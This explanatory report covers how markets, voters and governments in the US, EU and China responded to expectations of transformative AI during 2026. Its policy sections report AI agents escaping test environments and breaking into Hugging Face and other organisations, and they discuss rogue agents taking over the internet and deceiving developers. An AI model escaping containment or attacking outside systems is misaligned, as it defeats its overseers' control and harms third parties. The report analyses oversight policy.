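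People readily support action on AI when a pollster suggests it. In the same survey of 1,320 adults, conducted in June and July 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

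None of these questions asked people to give anything up. Hashim and colleagues cite the closest one, in which 60% wanted to slow AI down "even if that means China gets ahead of us". That is a real sacrifice, but it would not appear on a respondent's tax bill. A better test would specify a sacrifice such as $100 a year in tax or a two-year delay to a new cancer drug.

Telling people that transformative AI will arrive sooner may not change their minds much. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with about 2,400 American adults, some of whom read that it would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to participants' support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. This is a single experiment that predates the alarm of 2026, but it gives campaigners little reason to think that publicising an earlier date will create demand for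 preparation.

The public already supports requiring AI testing and incident reports, but governments risk few votes by doing nothing as long as AI remains well down voters' list of priorities.

### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

People can tell a pollster that humanity is almost certainly doomed without giving anything up, but someone who believed it would happen soon would have little reason to keep paying into a pension. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this idea to infer what investors expect, first in an online post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

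People save because they expect money to be useful to them later. If they expect AI to make them far richer, they save less now because extra money would matter less to them then. They also save less if they expect AI to kill them. Whether they expect AI to turn out well or badly, less money is available to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

Economists summarise the relationship in a formula:

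$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \theta g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience (how much they prefer having something now to having it a year later), and *δ* is the yearly probability of extinction. *g* is growth in consumption per person, and *θ* is how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer.

Suppose impatience is 1%, extinction is impossible and *θ* is 1. With ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If everyone knew that AI was about to raise growth to 30%, the real rate would be 31%. If there is a 20% chance of 30% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth, expected growth is 7.6% and the real rate is about 8.6%.

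That last figure is somewhat too high because it ignores uncertainty. Money is worth more to a lender if the boom never comes, so she gives that outcome more weight. Allowing for this lowers the rate on a one-year loan to about 7.7%. The correction is much larger for long loans. With a 20% chance that growth runs at 30% for a whole decade, the ten-year rate is only about 5.1%. Repayment would hardly matter to the lender in a boom that large, so she mostly wants compensation for the 20% chance that the boom happens. In this model, a 20% chance of a boom cannot add more than about 2.3 percentage points to the ten-year rate, however large the boom.

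Chow and colleagues ran a fuller version at the start of 2023. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction when it arrived and would otherwise lead to 30% growth. The table shows how much different timelines would add to the real rate on 30-year loans.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
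| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Each percentage point of yearly probability of transformative AI adds roughly one point to the predicted long-term real interest rate. A 50% chance within five years, or about 13% a year, adds 13 points, while a 50% chance within ten years, or nearly 7% a year, adds 6.5. Changing the risk of extinction from zero to certainty raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3% in the 45% case.

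Some of the simplifications behind these numbers could change the answer:

- Everyone shares in the gains. If only a few people get rich, the rest still have reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy count for most in setting asset prices, and that growth of 30% could hardly leave everyone else out.
- Extra money matters less to richer people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth is not one thing. If AI invents a treatment that adds decades to life, people may save harder to afford it.
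- A catastrophe kills everyone. A disaster that many people would survive gives them a reason to save more, which lowers rates.
- Somebody looks ahead. Households can be short-sighted, but professional investors must not be.

The historical evidence also covers only modest changes in growth. Real interest rates in several rich countries have tended to be higher before decades of faster growth, but growth was not near 30% in any of those decades.

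### What yields suggest now

At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%, below the 2.8% that the model predicts even with no chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

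Rates then rose sharply. The 10-year US real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise between late February and September was in real yields, so inflation fears were not the main cause.

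If AI had caused the whole 1.3-point increase since 2022, the rule above would imply that investors put the chance of transformative AI at about 1.3% a year, or 12% over ten years. That is slightly below the estimate for AGI implied by the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which was a 20% chance by 2039, or about 1.7% a year. It is far below what the shortest timelines imply. A 50% chance that 30% growth begins at the end of 2028, with no chance of it starting later, would add about six points to the ten-year rate.

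AI's actual share of the rise in bond yields is probably much smaller, because governments are borrowing heavily. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that the US deficit was heading for about 6% of national output. In an October survey of finance experts, *What is Driving Up Yields?* (Clark Center Forum, 2026), about 80%, weighted by their confidence, agreed that worsening government finances had contributed substantially to the rise.

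AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting a transformed economy. By mid-August 2026, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, twice as much as in all of 2025, and investors wanted higher returns to keep buying them. To borrow this much, the companies need only expect their data centres to be profitable. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested investors might be anticipating an AI productivity boom, but such a boom could fall well short of 30% growth.

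Two falls in AI shares during the autumn offered a rough test, because bond yields should drop if investors become less hopeful about AI. During the first, in mid-October, the ten-year yield, not adjusted for inflation, fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day despite two bad inflation reports, according to Yardeni (2026) in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. During the second, in early November, two-year and ten-year yields dropped, but the implied rate on a ten-year loan starting ten years later did not, according to Brooks (2026) in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. He blames public debt for the high long-term rates. Brooks's evidence is more relevant because beliefs about transformative AI in the late 2030s should affect the rate on that later loan most, though one week is a very short test.

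### Whether investors are right

One reading of these rates is that investors doubt transformative AI will come soon and forecasters should take their doubt seriously. Investors have money at stake and can sometimes detect what experts are trying to hide. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of radioactive metals barely moved. The economist Armen Alchian wrote a paper using these price movements to identify lithium as the bombs' secret ingredient, and his employer, RAND, suppressed it.

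The other reading is that investors are wrong. Chow and colleagues calculated that, if so, people who bet on rising interest rates could share at least $1 trillion from the US government bond market alone. Investors can be slow to see a disaster coming. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading between countries.

Another drawback of betting on transformative AI is that the winnings may be useless, because they arrive when everyone is about to be rich or about to die. This weakens the usual reason to trust a market, which is that people who know better will trade until the price is right. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before the technology arrives. They think the bet fails only if AI takes over before other investors can change their minds.

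Interest rates have risen since they wrote, so the bet went in the right direction. This is only weak evidence for short timelines, because the bet would also have gone that way if deficits alone had pushed rates up.

### Yields fall when better models come out

If investors think about transformative AI, bond yields should move when they learn something new about it. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, long-term yields fell, whereas the interest-rate argument predicts a rise. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

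The pattern could be chance, since plenty of other news affects bonds. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years, thousands of times, and checked how often yields moved as much. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. A second test with different assumptions gave 8% and 15% for the same windows. The evidence is suggestive but not strong.

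The researchers also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved earlier or later around the same time. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases for which the date moved earlier, which makes it less likely that the fall was due to chance. Investors seem to react to signs that AI is progressing faster, but it is hard to explain why they respond by accepting lower returns.

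If the standard theory is right, the typical AI model release either made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is an obvious response to a better model. Andrews and Farboodi list several other possible explanations, including that AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds with it.

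The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, based on public finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so the government is more likely to repay its debts comfortably. Official US estimates imply that for every dollar of revenue lost to slower productivity growth, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. By this account, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, about 4% of its market value. Investors could therefore accept lower yields because they expect AI to succeed. The effect depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue rather than giving it away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

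Economists' models differ on whether even very large changes from AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents one in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to be wealthy before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. The effect may also depend on the kind of AI model released. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall when companies release closed models but rise when they release models that anyone can download.

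Ordinary yields are therefore weak evidence that investors dismiss an AI boom, because in some models expecting a boom would lower yields. They are better evidence that investors don't see a substantial risk of extinction soon. In every model that Chow and colleagues review, a higher risk of death raises real rates, so investors who put a substantial probability on everyone dying within ten years should demand far more than 2.91%.

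### What share prices add

Very high prices for AI shares, whether or not they are a bubble, don't by themselves show that investors expect AI to transform the economy, because AI companies could be worth trillions without doing so. The American economy produces about $32 trillion a year. If AI permanently added 1% to that, or $320 billion, and AI companies kept half as profit, they would be worth $4 trillion at 25 times yearly profits, although most people would hardly notice the difference in their incomes.

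Share prices are also a poor measure of how much investors fear extinction, because shareholders would not be alive to collect dividends afterward. Even if investors were confident of a safe and enormous boom, the effect on share prices would be uncertain. Future profits would be larger, but if interest rates also rose, investors would pay less today for each dollar of those profits.

Companies' investment may be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that the companies expect high economic growth but are very uncertain how high. Chief executives who expect rapid growth and lenders who expect ordinary growth can both be sensible. An AI company's shareholders have no fixed limit on their gains if the boom comes, while someone who holds a government bond to maturity gets the same repayment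 either way.

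## What governments have done

Governments are responsible for much of the work of preparing for AI. By December 2026, the White House, Congress and the European Commission were paying attention to the risks of advanced AI, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had no federal law requiring those companies to make their most advanced models safe.

A government can take an interest in AI without proposing a law, propose a law without passing it, or pass a law that nobody can enforce. Enforcement takes staff, money, access to the models and plans for an emergency. Suppose an agency with four testers has to test every advanced model before release. If each test occupies two testers for three months, the agency can test eight models a year. If companies finish 20, it has to delay the other 12 or let them through untested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic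 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one proposed requirement for checks before release would have real force only once the government's testing centre could keep up with every new model.

### The bodies that check AI

| Government | Safety body | Resources | Power over the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 | £100 million to start | Tests them if the companies agree |
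| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded in 2023 | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Tests them if the companies agree |
| European Union | AI Office, founded in 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them on other work | Can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025 | A network of existing universities and laboratories | None of its own |

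Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, put the big technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would be 20,000 times CAISI's $10 million.

That ratio makes the gap look worse than it is, because inspecting something costs far less than building it. If the US government put ten evaluators in each of five leading companies, at $500,000 a year each including equipment, the total would be $25 million a year, which any rich country could afford. Finding the 50 people would be harder, since they can earn far more working for the companies. The evaluators would also achieve little unless the companies had to let them in.

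Since August 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots and similar services, and pass a security assessment, before offering them to the Chinese public. US federal agencies have no equivalent power. But Chinese officials designed these rules mainly to control the content that chatbots produce, and a company could follow them and still build a system that nobody could control. Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

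Plans for an AI emergency are even less developed. China added a mention of AI safety to its national emergency plan in early 2025. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell agencies to include AI in their plans for responding to security incidents. Neither step shows that anyone has rehearsed stopping a large group of AI agents running on several companies' computers.

At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one AI law enacted by Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. California went further: Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans for the most advanced models and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

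SB 53 also has gaps. It counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in by rogue AI agents that hurt nobody might therefore go unreported, unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

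The federal government had been trying to stop states from writing such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes this opposition to fear of overregulation, though it also finds a growing consensus that developers should publish their safety plans.

### From Mythos to the July letter

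The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had until then dismissed warnings about AI and national security for months and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

The first result was a modest executive order. The draft asked companies to let the government review new models for 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. Newsday quotes him as saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order he signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days. Companies could still decline to take part, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order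 creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

The same government moved faster to use AI than to check it. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists this as an achievement.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four such cases and Meta had reported an incident of its own. Outsiders depended heavily on what the companies chose to reveal, and METR's six-day visit to OpenAI covered only one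 incident.

Members of Congress reacted within days. On 23 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, from opposite parties, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (The Framework, 2026). On the same day, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte and Trahan had taken the bill from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier.

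On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that progress. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they wanted the option to slow down in case the world needed it, but were not yet asking anyone to do so.

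The signers said they went to the government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, since its rivals would overtake it. If two companies would both prefer to spend six more months on safety, but each would lose its customers if it paused alone, both will carry on until someone can hold them to a promise to pause.

By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed the letter, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Most employees had not signed. A rough count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the share at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff on the first evening. That is still a lot of people for one day, and the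 shares may have been low because few employees had seen the letter. Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Nine hours in September

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned of the threat AI poses to humanity. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that by 10 September, senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill they hoped to introduce within a week. House members begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep them in session so they could act.

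In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in safety is no longer enough, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He thinks rogue agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months. The same day, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had not joined any of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

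David Sacks replied that night that if OpenAI and Anthropic meant it, they could slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know it was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. But failing to slow down alone would not prove bad faith, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on has an honest reason to wait for a rule that covers them all. Still, it was fair to ask for evidence that the companies were sincere, and they have since supplied some.

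Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as they led China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the international agreements he had in mind, from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

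When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the United States and China agreed to something more limited than any of these, a channel for handling incidents involving AI. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't commit either to building AI more slowly. Trump told reporters on 29 September, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

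Trump also responded that day to the calls for a slowdown. He said that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would never "stifle" it, then signed a voluntary accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to check it again, and gives the results to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to.

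Senators held a hearing on AI the next day. Kokotajlo had urged a Senate subcommittee that month to require AI companies to be far more open, and a coalition of campaign groups had written to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and called for government-written standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

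The accord originally had no deadlines, but a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the six companies in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company must have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

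Outside auditors would be an improvement, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can influence how thorough the audit is. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and another $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid billions of dollars of debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but the accord has no equivalent board.

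### Three bills and no law

By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI and had passed none of them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
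|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for what models do unasked, and limits on the pace of development |

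The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would let the government act before a company releases anything. Evaluators would test even models meant only for internal use, and CAISI could cap how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much computing power goes into them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most older proposals deal with what a company sells and would do little about a model used only to design its successor.

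Proposals in Congress have also moved away from overriding state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, proposed in June, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought the bill was the best federal safety framework so far, but that this clause made it worse than nothing. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

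Bipartisan support has not grown in the same way. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan but had not joined the revised version, though they were still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on 19 November, and the draft text followed about two weeks later.

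Democrats take control of Congress in January, which will help these bills reach a vote. But Trump can veto them until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. A binding law before then therefore needs either many Republican votes or a change of mind from Trump. He might change it, since the accord he signed says that "over time" it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

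### Europe's first case

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include Claude and the models behind ChatGPT. Euronews reported in October that the summer's break-ins would be the first test of that enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).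 The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, including tests on a model before it goes on sale, and both break-ins happened during testing. The Commission could still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

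If the exemption holds, EU law will barely cover the stage that Kokotajlo and others expect to be most dangerous, when a company uses a model it has never sold to automate its own research. If the Commission wins, the EU will have some authority over what happens inside American labs, but only while those labs want to do business in Europe.

Even a completed law takes effect slowly. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules on general-purpose models did not apply until a year later, and the AI Office could not enforce them until a year after that. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

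### Whether the companies have slowed

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after the summer's incidents, and on 28 September it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said on television that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

Anthropic took longer to give specific figures for its promise. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what the company would do voluntarily. It will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

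Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is left almost speechless by the offer. He had earlier compared AI companies to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 12 weeks in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because the company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

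The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the argument of the July letter, since a company that waits loses ground only if others don't wait too. It also fits the suspicion that Anthropic will give up very little on its own. Investors do not seem to have thought the pledge expensive, as the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

The overall pace of AI progress is a better test of whether companies have slowed down than any single pledge, and the evidence suggests they have not. METR found in its November assessment that progress had sped up, whether or not it counted other companies' models alongside Anthropic's. Kokotajlo's test was visibly slower progress towards automated research, and by that test the companies had not slowed by October. METR's assessment came too early to show the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay, and outsiders can't easily tell whether training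 would have started on time without the delay.

In September the heads of the four leading companies said that AI should develop more slowly, but in December each could still decide what that meant. Sacks was right that it is easier to call for a slowdown than to carry one out. But the year's events give more support to the letter's signers, who had predicted that companies in a race would not slow down much by themselves.

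### Five months and no law

To someone who thinks society is under-reacting, the warnings in 2026 were about as clear as they could have been short of a disaster, and the government's response was inadequate. AI agents broke into other organisations. More than a thousand of the people building the technology asked the government for help, the heads of the companies asked for regulation, and most voters agreed with them. Trump had already watered down his one order on early access before signing it, and he responded to the September alarm with an accord that no court can enforce.

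A more optimistic view is that the political system is responding as evidence arrives. *Toward a Federal Framework* still describes Washington as hostile to regulating advanced AI, but by December members of Congress were drafting a bill to put inspectors inside AI companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says that seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill is fast for Congress on any issue. Hashim and colleagues, who want strong regulation, think politicians have moved in a few months from vague statements to bills that address the real risks.

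Congress has passed no law in the five months since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that it will not act, because reforms after two earlier crises took longer. President George W. Bush signed a law overhauling corporate accounting eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The main American law on financial reform came 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. A law responding to the attack would come by March 2027 if it took as long as the accounting law, and by May 2028 if it took as long as the financial reform.

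Enron and Lehman Brothers cost people enormous sums before Congress acted, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 did much less damage. Lawmakers deserve credit for writing serious bills without waiting for a catastrophe. But ruined investors kept demanding action in 2002 and 2009, and nobody yet knows whether worry about AI will last until a vote. In September, Gold expected a bipartisan Senate bill within a week, but it was not among the three major proposals in December.

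The two readings differ mainly on what government is for. Financial reform after a crash can do a lot of good because there will be other crashes. But if the first real AI disaster is irreversible, even a law that Congress passes within eight months will come too late to help.

### Eighteen months

The biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, in the view of Hashim and colleagues, is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Other measures have had very different lead times:

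| Measure | Decision | Start | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Hired by the end of December 2026 | 3 months |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | Not yet passed | 18 months after passing | 18 months |
| The EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Law in force in August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months |

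Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act at the end of March 2027, which would be remarkably quick, most of it would not take effect until the end of September 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human research teams during 2027, about a year before inspections would begin. The median expert thinks AGI is more likely to come around 2050. On that timeline, inspections would begin two decades before AGI, and Congress could take longer to get the rules right.

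The tests would also change in that time. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, after 18 months AI would be completing tasks 32 times as long as those it could complete when the Act passed. Standards written in the first months could be out of date before anyone had to meet them, which is a good reason to let the regulator revise them without going back to Congress.

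Some of the wait is unavoidable, because the Commerce Department would have to write standards, recruit evaluators and arrange for them to work inside the companies. It could not enforce the rule without evaluators. The emergency power alone is not enough in the meantime, because the Commerce Secretary has to know that a model is dangerous before halting it. Until the evaluators arrive, the Secretary would depend on whatever the companies chose to share.

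California's experience suggests that Congress could shorten the wait by bringing reporting rules into force first and leaving licensing and limits on pace until the regulator is ready. Reporting rules can start within three months because companies already hold the information, and the Commerce Secretary would use the reports to decide when to invoke the emergency power. Congress could also pay CAISI to start hiring before it agrees on the rest, since the government will need people who can judge a safety test under all three bills.
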